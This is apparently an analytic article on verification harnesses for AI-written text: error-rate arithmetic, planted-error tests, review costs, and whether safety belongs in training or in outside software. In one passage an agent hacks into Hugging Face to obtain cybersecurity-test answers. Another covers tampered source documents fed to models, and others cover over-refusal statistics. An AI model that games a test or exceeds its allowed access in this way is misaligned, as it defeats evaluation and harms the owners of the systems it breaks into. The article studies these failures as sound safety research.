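The harness removes about a third of the errors from a draft that has 10, but it raises the number of errors to 2.9 in a draft that starts with 2. A better draft has fewer errors to repair but almost as many true claims that the harness could make false.

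Setting the repairs equal to the damage gives the draft error rate at which the harness has no net effect:

*a* × *h* / (*a* × *h* + *R* × *c*).

For these values it is 0.02 / 0.54, or 3.7%. Aigazine reports an error rate of 0.8% for GPT-5.2. If a draft's claims were wrong at that rate, this harness would roughly triple the number of errors.

The cardiology harness had far fewer false alarms than the example but also caught fewer errors. Counting the estimated 452 errors it accepted, it caught about 39% of errors (284 of 736) and wrongly flagged about 1.7% of true claims. At these rates, the formula predicts a fall from 4.9 to 4.0 errors per 100 claims and a break-even point of 1.3%. This improvement is smaller than the fall of a third calculated earlier because that calculation counted only the repair failures and damage that the verifier still flagged.

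As drafts improve, avoiding false alarms becomes more important than catching every error. One way to reduce false alarms is to edit only when two verifiers agree. If a second verifier had the same rates as the first and their mistakes were independent, the draft with 2 errors would end up with 1.4 instead of 2.9. But the cardiology judges made many of the same mistakes. If the second verifier supported as many of the correct flags and false alarms as the cardiology judge did, the draft would end up with 2.1 errors, slightly more than it started with. The limits on editing described earlier should also lower the harm rate.

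The formula treats all errors as equally serious, so a builder may want to calculate it separately for drug doses and biographical dates. It doesn't count true information that the rewriter deletes or weakens. It also assumes that recall stays the same as drafts improve, but a better model's remaining errors may be harder to find. If so, the break-even point is higher than the formula gives.

### Testing with planted errors

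To measure error recall, a tester needs a text in which all the errors are known. Planting errors is the quickest way to get one, and Huang and colleagues describe a practical method. They collected mistakes from real AI-written reports and sorted them by the stage of research at which they arise:

- collecting sources, such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper
- analysing them, such as reversing cause and effect
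- generalising from them, such as dropping a qualifier.

They then introduced similar mistakes into real sentences. This saves time because a person only has to confirm that the change made the sentence false, without researching the whole subject.

The planted errors should resemble those the harness is likely to miss. In the cardiology audit, two thirds of the known errors involved a shifted number or a change in the strength of a recommendation, while only a tenth attributed something to the guideline that it didn't contain. A test made of invented papers and absurd dates would therefore overestimate the harness's recall.

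Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because an overall figure can hide a weakness. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) planted seven kinds of error in datasets compiled from scientific papers. A combination of detectors caught 81% of them with a precision of 85%. It caught every error of unit or scale but only 78% of copied errors.

Even a well-made set of planted errors can overstate a detector's precision on real text. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors to find false statements planted in scientific peer reviews. The best one identified reviews containing an error with a precision of 96% and a recall of 85%. The team then tested a detector of the same design on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 errors. It caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors. That is about 250 false alarms, so its precision was about 7%.

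Errors were much rarer in the real reviews, but that explains only part of the fall in precision. If half of the reviews in the first test contained errors, the published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, the detector would have raised about 40 false alarms on the real reviews, and about a third of its flags would have been correct. The rest of the fall came from a higher false-alarm rate on real text, partly because reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the papers and the detector treated these as the reviewers' own.

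*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) warns against comparing detection scores from tests built in different ways, because the scores depend on where the errors come from and how the tester splits the text into claims. A builder should therefore use planted errors to compare versions of one harness, and natural text to estimate how it will perform in use.

A test also needs unaltered copies of the texts, to show whether the verifier reacts to the error or would have flagged the passage anyway. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one planted error. They tested eight designs for a model that compares a note with the consultation transcript, and measured how often each design scored the flawed copy lower, where guessing would give 50%.

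The models preferred the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs when the team had added or altered a fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it had removed one. A rewriter may delete supported facts while correcting false ones, and a model that tests the rewriter by judging whether the new text is accurate will probably not notice what is missing.

Fox and colleagues got better results by listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one. The method still missed most of the notes with omissions. With the instructions split across a series of prompts, it detected 24.6% of those notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. With the same instructions in a single prompt, it detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. A harness already has a list of the draft's supported claims, so it can check the rewritten text for each one in the same way.

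An unexpected flag may be correct, because the original text can contain errors that nobody planted. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms in a test of this kind. Of these, 22 were other genuine errors, 2 came from labelling mistakes, and 1 was unclear, so none was a confirmed false alarm. Song's comparison of models as reviewers, described earlier, would have benefited from the same review.

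### Reviewing accepted claims blind

Planted errors can't show how many natural errors get past the verifier, so people also need to check a sample of the claims it accepted. The reviewers shouldn't see the verdicts, because knowing that the harness accepted a claim may make them less likely to question it.

The sample has to be fairly large. If reviewers find no errors among *n* randomly chosen claims, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 claims with no errors to show that the rate is probably below 1%. The cardiology review covered 100 claims, too few to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 6%.

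Sampling more heavily where errors are likely makes better use of the reviewers' time. In the cardiology review, 27% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The tester then has to weight the results by the size of each group, as in the calculation above. Without the weights, the estimated error rate in the cardiology review would have been 5% instead of 3.2%.

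Reviewers may also agree with whatever they are shown. *One note in three* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, used a panel of models to find errors in clinical notes written by AI. Two doctors upheld 32 of the 33 errors they checked. But the researchers had also mixed in 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, and the doctors upheld all 13 of those too. Either the panel had rejected real errors or the doctors were accepting almost anything presented as an error. A tester can tell which by mixing in some flags known to be false.

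Existing human-written texts may not be a reliable answer key either. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts of their consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 7.1 per note in one collection and 10.7 in the other. A harness scored against those notes would be penalized for correct answers wherever the notes were wrong.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't solve this problem and is easy to misread. In one of Vladika and colleagues' tests, four doctors all agreed in 85% of cases, but their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.16. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, which was high here because nearly all the verdicts were correct. A report should give both figures and the share of cases in each category.

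### Audit-then-Score: correcting the answer key

Experts also miss errors when they work alone. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were tests with known answers, which the team had hidden among the others. The experts judged only 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

The experts' 60.8% accuracy mainly shows that they accepted many of the planted errors. Four out of five hidden claims were unsupported, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored about 80%. The 60.8% figure doesn't measure how often experts are right about ordinary claims.

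The team's solution, called Audit-then-Score, treats the answer key as something that a verifier can challenge:

1. Experts label the claims and write down their reasons. This is the first version of the answer key.
2. A verifier checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An expert compares the two sets of reasons and changes the key only if the verifier's case is stronger.
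4. The team scores the verifier against the revised key.

The experts audited three agents, each more capable than the one before. The third, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, got 87.2% of the benchmark's claims right. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

In the first round, the agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the experts with the agent's help did better than either did alone. When an expert was wrong and the agent was right, the expert changed to the right answer in 80% of cases. When the expert was right and the agent was wrong, the agent misled the expert in about 17% of cases. Both were wrong in 11% of all cases, and none of those errors was corrected, because the method can only fix a mistake when the expert and the agent disagree.

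Some of the improvement may have come from the experts looking at the claims again. The experiment had no control group of experts who rechecked their answers without an agent's evidence. The published accuracy combines the hidden true and false claims, so it doesn't show whether the experts began to reject more true claims as they caught more errors.

Builders can use the method to improve a test set gradually. The first round of labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the number of claims that needed their attention then fell from 621 to 361, 247 and finally 182. Auditing a random half of the disagreements still raised accuracy to 85.3% after three rounds. The harness under test shouldn't be the only source of challenges to the answer key, because the key could gradually come to reflect that harness's biases. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever changes have affected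 more than 5% of the verdicts, and they keep the hidden claims as a fixed check.

### Repeated runs and complete tests

A single run can mislead even with a perfect answer key. Of the errors the verifier detected in each cardiology set-up, it caught only about 12% in all three runs and more than half in just one. To measure how much of this variation comes from the verifier, a tester can save one draft and its extracted claims, then run the verifier on them several times. Repeating the whole process with new drafts then measures how much users' answers will vary. This needn't be expensive, since Masimov and colleagues' entire project cost about $52.

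A flag deserves more trust when several set-ups agree on it. Claims that all four cardiology set-ups flagged at some point were errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims that only one flagged. Counting each distinct claim once, requiring flags from at least three set-ups would have raised flag precision from 37% to 51% and kept 64% of the known errors.

A complete test has to include the rewriter, because a correct verdict can still lead to a bad edit. Huang recommends measuring corrections and new errors separately, and checking whether the supported parts of the original survive. If only the net change is counted, a harness that fixes ten errors and adds eight looks the same as one that fixes two and adds none. People should compare the draft with the final text claim by claim, including the sentences the harness wasn't supposed to change.

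Some of the test drafts should contain no errors, so that every change of meaning counts as damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues ran FactCorrector on 100 true claims, each paired with both supporting and contradicting documents. A separate model judged that FactCorrector had changed the meaning of 13% to 40% of the claims, depending on which model FactCorrector used. The rate should be lower on ordinary drafts, where most true claims don't have documents that contradict them.

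## What checking costs and how to spend a limited budget

Checking a text can cost more than writing it. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) describes a system that writes clinical notes from patients' records and then checks them. For each patient encounter, writing cost 2.0 cents and checking 7.6 cents. Model companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word), and the checking models read more than twice as many tokens as the writing model.

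Search services charge for queries on top of the cost of tokens, and users have to wait for the result. Human review costs far more. The 944 claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark took experts and the team's own annotators over 400 hours. At the experts' rate of about $30 an hour, that comes to about $13 per claim for four rounds of labelling.

The reader also loses any true statements that the harness deletes or weakens. Mohri and Hashimoto's threshold, for example, removed about half of the claims in GPT-4's biographies.

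### Why one check costs 500 times as much as another

Masimov and colleagues' cardiology harness cost about 1.65 cents per checked answer, including the draft and any corrections. An answer had between seven and eight claims, so each claim cost about a fifth of a cent. DeepFact-Eval, which searches the open web, cost $1.16 per claim.

| | Cardiology harness | DeepFact-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Where it searches | Four guidelines in a local index | The open web |
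| Searches per claim | One lookup per check | Up to two rounds of five queries |
| Material per claim | Five passages | Up to 40 sources |
| Model for most of the checking | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Input tokens per claim | About 4,200 | About 517,000 |
| Cost per claim | About $0.002 | $1.16 |

DeepFact-Eval used about 120 times as many input tokens per claim, and GPT-4.1 cost five times as much per token as GPT-4.1-mini in December 2025. Together, these differences give a factor of about 600, which is enough to explain the gap.

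A working harness would cost slightly more than either figure. Masimov and colleagues spread the cost of each draft over four search set-ups. Huang and colleagues calculated their figure from token prices, which leaves out search fees. At an assumed one cent per query, ten queries would add ten cents per claim.

Checking a claim against a local index is cheap only if the index contains the answer. About 8% of the cardiology harness's flags were on claims that were correct according to sources outside its four guidelines.

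In Anthropic's own data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat.

### Grouping the claims in a long report

At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost $232 for a report with 200 claims. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that checks related claims together:

| Claims per group | Cost for 200 claims | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught |
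|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $232 | 83.4% | About 79% |
| 5 | $60 | 77.9% | About 65% |
| 10 | $42 | 76.3% | About 60% |

The last column, estimated from the published precision and recall, shows a bigger loss than the accuracy column does. All three versions accepted 88% to 89% of the supported claims, so nearly all of the extra mistakes were missed errors.

Checking claims together can work better than checking them separately when they are all about the same document. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to find factual errors in peer reviews of research papers. On reviews of language-technology papers, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.63 when it checked each comment separately with moderate reasoning, and 0.49, no better than guessing, when it did so without reasoning. When it checked all the comments in a review together without reasoning, its AUROC was 0.68, at 7.7% of the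 cost of separate checks with moderate reasoning.

None of these scores is high, but the comparison suggests grouping claims by source instead of by topic. Claims about one paper can be checked against the same evidence, while two claims on the same topic may need different documents.

### Waiting time

The reported delays from checking range from a couple of seconds to more than a minute. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a workplace assistant that extracts passages from documents, matches them to the original text and answers from the matched passages. This raised the average response time from about 10 seconds to 12. The matching is fast because it only compares wording, which also means it can't show whether the document is right.

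Looking up new information takes longer. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), agents retrieving financial data took 25 to 45 seconds per query with reasoning switched on. The clinical-note system took 76.8 seconds per encounter.

If checking a claim takes 40 seconds, checking 200 claims one at a time would take more than two hours, but checking 20 at a time would take about seven minutes. Anthropic reports that running sub-agents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. Parallel searches cost as much as sequential ones, and Anthropic's lead agent has to wait for the slowest sub-agent in each set.

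### When to stop searching

A larger search budget doesn't necessarily give better verdicts. When GPT-Researcher's spending rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) found no clear benefit from extra searching. It compared a single search with methods that let a model plan further searches, testing them on 293 claims with either Wikipedia or archived web pages as the source. The methods with further searches made roughly two to ten times as many model calls as the single search. The most elaborate one raised accuracy on real-world claims from 36% to 42%, but the difference could be due to chance. Simply repeating the single search changed the verdict on 32 of the 293 claims. The experiment used one small model, and a stronger one might search better.

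The same team ran the test on small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, and in 33 of them it already had all the evidence the human annotators had used. In five, the model reasoned correctly but entered the opposite verdict. A program that worked out the verdict from the model's notes on each passage would have got all five right without another search.

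Anthropic found that token use explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information. This is compatible with the other results, because more searching helps only when evidence is missing. A builder can examine a sample of wrong verdicts and pay for more searches only if the verifier often lacked the necessary evidence.

Stopping early can avoid a lot of checking if most cases are easy. The clinical-note system finished 71.1% of its encounters after one round. *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking the answers of search agents, limits its use of resources by stopping early and storing evidence for reuse. But a check that stops early may rely on a first source that is out of date, and a bad document in the store can spoil the verdicts on several claims. A harness should therefore run a fresh search for claims that could do serious harm.

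### Ranking claims by consequence and doubt

To choose which claims experts should check, Huang and colleagues rated each claim's importance to the report from 1 to 5. In their example, 40% of the claims sampled for checking come from the top level, 35% from the next, 20% from the middle, 5% from the second lowest and none from the lowest. Within each level, they favoured claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

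A research-agent checker cost $0.62 per claim, so a harness needs a cheaper way to flag doubtful claims. It could use failed code checks, missing citations or a small model's verdicts. It should also rank claims by the harm an error could do, since a wrong drug dose may barely affect a report's argument but could seriously harm a patient.

If claims are ranked by how doubtful they seem, a false claim that looks ordinary may rank low. A builder can measure how often this happens by fully checking a random sample of low-ranked claims from many reports.

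### Running cheap checks first

Another way to save money is to check every claim with a cheap verifier and use an expensive one only when needed. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses a small model to test whether a passage supports a claim. Claims that the small model classifies as supported with more than 99% confidence pass, and a larger model checks the rest.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured what this approach saves and misses. They gave 495 claims, each with its evidence, to the classifier Jev and to GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims.

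| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 claims | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.05 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| Jev, with Astra for uncertain cases | $2.92 | 74.1% | 19.2% |

Combining Jev with Astra cost a third as much as using Astra alone and had similar accuracy, but it let more unsupported claims through. Choosing at random which claims to send to Astra worked about as well as choosing the same share by Jev's confidence. A harness may therefore lose little by escalating the claims where an error would do the most harm.

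Jev was much more reliable when its confidence was very high. Among the 35% of claims where its confidence was highest, it accepted only 2.1% of the unsupported ones.

A stronger verifier misses fewer errors but can remove most of the savings from using a smaller model. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had OpenAI models check a smaller model's answers to hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while two stronger verifiers accepted 5% to 9%. But one of the stronger verifiers, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, and every rejection meant paying for a new answer from an expensive model.

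The cheap verifier, GPT-4o-mini, was worse at catching errors in better drafts. On easier problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model but 55% of those from a much larger one, probably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler.

The errors a cheap verifier misses don't appear in its own records. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrected answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Its verdicts implied that about 3% of the answers users would receive were wrong, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These were mathematics problems, so the rates may not apply to factual claims, but the gap is another reason to review a random sample of accepted claims.

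Song and colleagues saved money by dividing the work between GPT-5.5 and Jev. GPT-5.5 rewrote each review comment as explicit statements without seeing the paper, and Jev checked those statements against the paper. This was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 read the paper for every comment, at roughly half the cost. The main risk is that rewriting can distort the comment. In a sample of false alarms on language-technology reviews, 58% arose because GPT-5.5 had changed or blurred what the reviewer said.

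### Sending disagreements to people

Disagreement between two verifiers is a good way to choose claims for human review. In the cardiology audit, 27.3% of the accepted claims that the second model disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other accepted claims.

The second model disputed 11 of the 300 accepted claims it re-examined. At those rates, the 300 would include about nine or ten missed errors, and reviewing only the 11 would find three of them, or about a third of the errors for less than 4% of the reviewing work. The second model's judgements cost about 0.7 cents each. But because it disputed only 11 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among them runs from about 10% to 57%.

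People can also review a fixed number of the most suspicious claims. Song and colleagues simulated an editor who reads the three most suspicious comments on each paper. Their method found an error in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5, when each checked all of a review's comments together.

### A budget for one report

The best use of the next dollar depends on how many errors it is likely to find. Suppose that 10% of the claims in a report are wrong. The figures above then give these costs:

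| Check | Cost per claim | Chance of finding an error | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search in groups of ten | $0.21 | 6% | $3.50 |
| Searching one claim at a time instead | $0.95 extra | 1.9% extra | $50 |
| Expert review of a disputed claim | $13 | 27.3% | $48 |
| Expert review of an undisputed claim | $13 | 2.2% | $590 |

Grouped searches are the best value for most claims. Individual searches make sense only when a missed error would cost the reader more than about $50. Expert review of undisputed claims is rarely worthwhile except to measure the harness's error rate.

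Some claims are better left unchecked even when the budget allows a search. Grouped checking wrongly flags about 11% of supported claims. If the rewriter repairs and damages claims at the rates in the cardiology audit, grouped checking reduces the number of errors only when more than about 5% of the claims are wrong. The error rate among simple background statements may well be lower than that.

Here is one way to spend up to $100 on a report with 200 claims:

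| Step | Claims | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks of links, quotations, dates and sums | All 200 | Almost nothing |
| Individual web searches for the most harmful possible errors | 20 | $23.20 |
| Web searches in groups of ten | 140 | $29.40 |
| Search fees for 340 queries at an assumed 1 cent each | – | $3.40 |
| Second judge for accepted claims, and rechecks of rewritten ones, at 1 cent each | Up to 180 | $1.80 |
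| Expert review of disputed claims | 3 | $39.00 |
| No search | 40 | $0 |
| Total | | $96.80 |

The search fees would be higher if a group of claims needed more queries than a single claim. The 40 claims that get no search are background statements that passed the code checks. The drafting model rarely gets such statements wrong, and no conclusion or decision depends on them.

At the cardiology study's rate, the second judge would dispute about five accepted claims. The expert would review the three that could do the most harm, and the harness would treat the other two as unverified.

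If 16 of the 160 searched claims were wrong, the searches would catch about 10. The second judge might lead to one or two more, so several errors would probably remain. The report should therefore include a note such as this:

> A program searched for evidence on 160 of the 200 factual statements in this report. It skipped the other 40, marked °, which give background and do not affect the conclusions. In tests, this kind of search missed between a fifth and two fifths of unsupported statements.

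Readers need the marks because they couldn't work out from a general warning which statements to check for themselves. The harness also needs separate labels for "not checked" and "no evidence found", so that readers know whether it searched for evidence.

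## Whether safety belongs inside the model or around it

If a language model invents references, the company that made it can train it to stop, or a developer using the model can add software that looks up each reference and removes the false ones. The same choice between training and outside software arises for every kind of failure.

Fact-checking can catch only false or unsupported assertions. An AI agent can delete a customer's files and then truthfully report doing so. A summary of a drug trial can leave out a serious side effect, and an essay on a disputed question can cite ten sound studies from one side and none from the other. Instructions for making a poison can be accurate. A harness that extracts and checks claims would pass all of these texts, because no single claim in them is wrong.

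Whether safety belongs inside the model or around it therefore depends on where the information needed to notice a failure can be found, and on whether the failure can be corrected in time. A search can catch a wrong date before anyone reads it, but if files have already been deleted, checking the finished text comes too late to restore them.

### The case for safeguards around the model

The general argument for outside safeguards has four premises:

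1. The same model behaves differently depending on its instructions, the software that runs it and its surroundings.
2. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and calling a model safe or unsafe on its own is a mistake.
3. Few people can influence how the leading companies train their models, but anyone can build a harness.
4. The next very powerful model may have dangerous tendencies, and a widely used harness could still steer it towards safer behaviour.

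The first premise is well supported. *The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3% of a set of questions with an ordinary prompt, but only 16.4% inside a harness.

The second premise is too strong. A model's behaviour varies with its surroundings, but some tendencies persist across most of them. A model that gets 1% of its claims wrong is a safer component than one that gets 10% wrong, though neither figure is enough to determine how safe the finished system will be.

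The third premise is true and gives outside researchers a good reason to work on harnesses. But building a harness is much easier than showing that it works, as the hand-checked cardiology harness demonstrated. The fourth premise depends on people choosing to use the harness. It is also weaker for fact-checking harnesses than for those that limit what a model can do, since a model with dangerous tendencies could do harm without stating anything false.

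Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, thinks the harness may matter more than the choice of model. He describes the harness as all the code between the user and the model, and says in ISMG's *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model* that models seem "largely interchangeable". They may be interchangeable for tasks that many models do well, but they aren't yet for fact-checking, where DeepFact-Eval's accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 87.2% depending on which model ran it.

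### Fresh evidence, records and replaceable parts

Three further arguments apply more directly to verification harnesses. The strongest is that a harness can find evidence the model never saw. A model trained in 2025 could not have learned the full results of the Swedish screening trial, which came out in 2026, however well it was trained to be honest. Models can now find some of this evidence themselves by searching the web while they write, but they may misread it or stop searching too early, so a separate check remains useful.

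A harness can also record the passages it found for each claim, the verdict and the edit, so a reviewer can work out which step went wrong. Nobody can read a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, in the same way. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues illustrate the need for records with Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated income averaging to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A Royal Commission found the method unlawful. The scheme had no register of sources and no published criteria for reviewing decisions. Records might have exposed the problem sooner, but they would not have made the method lawful.

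Finally, a builder can replace one part of a harness without changing the rest. Séb Krier, a specialist in AI governance, points out in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that fixing a model's behaviour may take another training run, while a programmer can add a checker or tighten a permission fairly quickly. Krier also argues that splitting work between agents makes their messages easier to log and limit. But changing one part can disrupt another. For example, a confidence threshold fitted to one drafting model may be wrong for its replacement.

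In Krier's main example, an agent that is supposed to solve a cybersecurity test instead breaks into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Krier proposes a verifier that accepts a solution only if the record of the agent's steps shows that it used the intended method. This would remove the reward for cheating, but the break-in would already have happened. To prevent the break-in, the harness would have to block the agent's connection to the site.

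### What happened when ten models used the same harness

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether one harness can improve many models, in a study published by Flinders University. They gave ten models from five companies 146 questions about South Australian public services, covering subjects such as court procedure, housing and mental health crises.

Their harness added rules to the prompt, limited searches to a register of 951 government sources, and made the model fill in a form stating whether it was answering, refusing or passing the question to a person. Most of this happened before or during the writing, so the harness mainly controlled the drafting model rather than checking a finished draft.

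The models refused between 1.4% and 97.3% of the questions with an ordinary prompt, and between 6.8% and 28.8% with the harness. The F1 score for refusing the right questions rose for all ten models, by 0.02 to 0.65. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, had the highest score, 0.87. Claude Opus 4.7 should have answered all the low-risk questions, but it refused 92.9% of them with the ordinary prompt and none with the harness.

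These results are less impressive than they look:

- Only 16 of the 146 questions called for a refusal.
- The harness used the test's own answer labels to decide when to add an instruction about refusing. A working harness would need a classifier to make that decision, and the classifier would make mistakes. The team disclosed this and acknowledged that the test can't separate the gain in F1 from the effect of the hints.
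- Without the form, a program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". It would have counted "I cannot find that information, but generally..." as a refusal even if a useful answer followed. Some of the fall in needless refusals may therefore come from the change in how the team counted them.

The low-risk questions came with no hints about refusing, so the fall in needless refusals is better evidence than the gain in F1. But a harness could refuse exactly the right questions and still let through false answers to the rest.

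The study's results on citations are more relevant to factual claims. With the harness, 77% of responses cited a source, compared with about 60% for ordinary retrieval. In the responses with citations, the team's checking program found that the evidence backed only 27% of the citations on average. The harness made the models similar in how often they cited sources, but the share of citations backed by evidence was 59% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which cited sources more often than any other model.

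A small test shows a risk of telling a model to trust its sources. The team added false or malicious text to six government documents and gave them to two models. The harness passed on the false material in 2 of 12 responses, versus 1 of 12 for ordinary retrieval. After the team added instructions to look for signs of tampering, that fell to 0 of 12. The counts are too small to show that either difference is real, and the team tested the fix on the same six documents. Still, the fix required changing only the prompt and the form, which supports the argument for replaceable parts. The study did not measure the harness's cost or delay.

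### The case for safeguards inside the model

A harness protects only the people who use it. Someone can send the same question straight to the model, or build a product that omits the checks to save money. Training, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour wherever the model runs.

People can also remove trained safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a harness, and can train it further to weaken its tendency to refuse or to admit uncertainty. A company that keeps its weights private can enforce both kinds of safeguard, because it can run the harness on its own servers, where customers can't switch it off. So the important difference is often who controls the system. Training still has an advantage with careless users, because removing it takes deliberate effort and leaving out a harness takes none.

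Cost is a stronger argument for training. A company pays to train a model once, but a harness adds a cost to every answer. At 1.65 cents per answer, the cardiology harness would cost $16,500 for a million answers. With grouped web searches at 21 cents per claim, checking a million answers of ten claims each would cost $2.1 million. A harness can reduce this by checking only the claims where an error would matter, and companies have to repeat training for each new model. Even so, training is probably the only affordable safeguard for brief answers to casual questions.

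The third argument is that verifiers are models too, so they can make the same errors as the drafting model, and a persuasive draft might mislead them. As drafts improve, the harm from a verifier's false alarms can also outweigh the benefit of its corrections.

Krier replies to some of this, saying that a harness can limit persuasion by restricting what one agent may send to another, for example to a yes or no. A verification harness does something similar when it gives the verifier only a claim and its evidence, without the draft's arguments. Krier also says that checking work is generally easier than producing it. This is true of formal proofs, but checking facts can be harder than writing them down. The clinical-note system described earlier spent nearly four times as much on checking as on writing. In DeepFact's experiment, specialists working alone misjudged about two fifths of the hidden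 test claims.

Krier argues more convincingly that each check can be narrow. Deciding whether a passage contains the figure 44% takes much less ability than writing a good report on breast cancer screening. The verifier doesn't have to know more than the drafting model if it has better evidence. Krier accepts that models still need to be aligned and presents harnesses as an addition to that work.

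### Why models learn to guess

Some errors are easier to prevent than to catch. *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, traces many false statements to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. *Why language models hallucinate* shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

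Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual tests discourage it because guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with errors. Adding a few tests for hallucination won't help much if developers choose their models mainly by their scores on the usual tests.

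The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state in each question how confident the model must be to answer. For example, a confidence target of 90% goes with a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer.

This is the best argument for working on the model, because a harness can't remove this cause of error. Searching doesn't remove it either, since a model that finds nothing still does better by guessing if the scoring rewards guesses. But better scoring wouldn't prevent every error. A model may be sure of a false statement it learned from many sources, and it would then answer confidently under any confidence target. A harness could still catch that error by finding a better source.

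### Training models to admit uncertainty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The models almost never abstained, although they were explicitly warned of severe penalties for wrong answers. This suggests that a harness can't rely on a warning in the drafting prompt, although newer models may respond better.

Mohamadi and colleagues propose changing the training reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the same scheme with λ = 1, in a training method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model gives three wrong answers to a question and abstains once. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. With *TruthRL*'s reward,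 the average is −0.75, so the abstention scores 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below, and training makes abstention more likely.

The same method can teach a model to abstain too soon. If all four answers are abstentions, their rewards are again equal and learning stops, even if the model could have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it keeps accuracy from improving and can even lower it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

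But users need different trade-offs. In experiments on logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that each penalty produced a model suited to a different level of risk, so a hospital and a quiz website that share one model can't both have the best setting. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single model could serve both if the instructions stated the confidence target, but the model would have to follow such instructions. Until models do, a harness is a practical way for each builder to set a separate threshold.

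### Training confidence in each claim

Abstaining works for short questions, but a biography may contain 20 true claims and 3 doubtful ones. CURE, which Liu and Wang (2026) present in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to give each claim its own confidence score. It does this in four steps:

1. The model learns from examples to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. VeriScore, the search-based checker, tests the claims, and another model corrects the confidence scores to match.
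2. Further training rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
3. The model sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidence scores, and learns to prefer the version with corrected scores.
4. The model earns 0.4 points for each true claim and loses 0.6 for each false one, so adding a claim pays only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. This reward affects only the words of the claims, leaving the confidence scores alone.

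When the trained model answers a question, the system can drop claims below a chosen confidence and show the confidence scores beside the rest. In effect, the model performs the extraction step of a harness and estimates the verdicts from memory.

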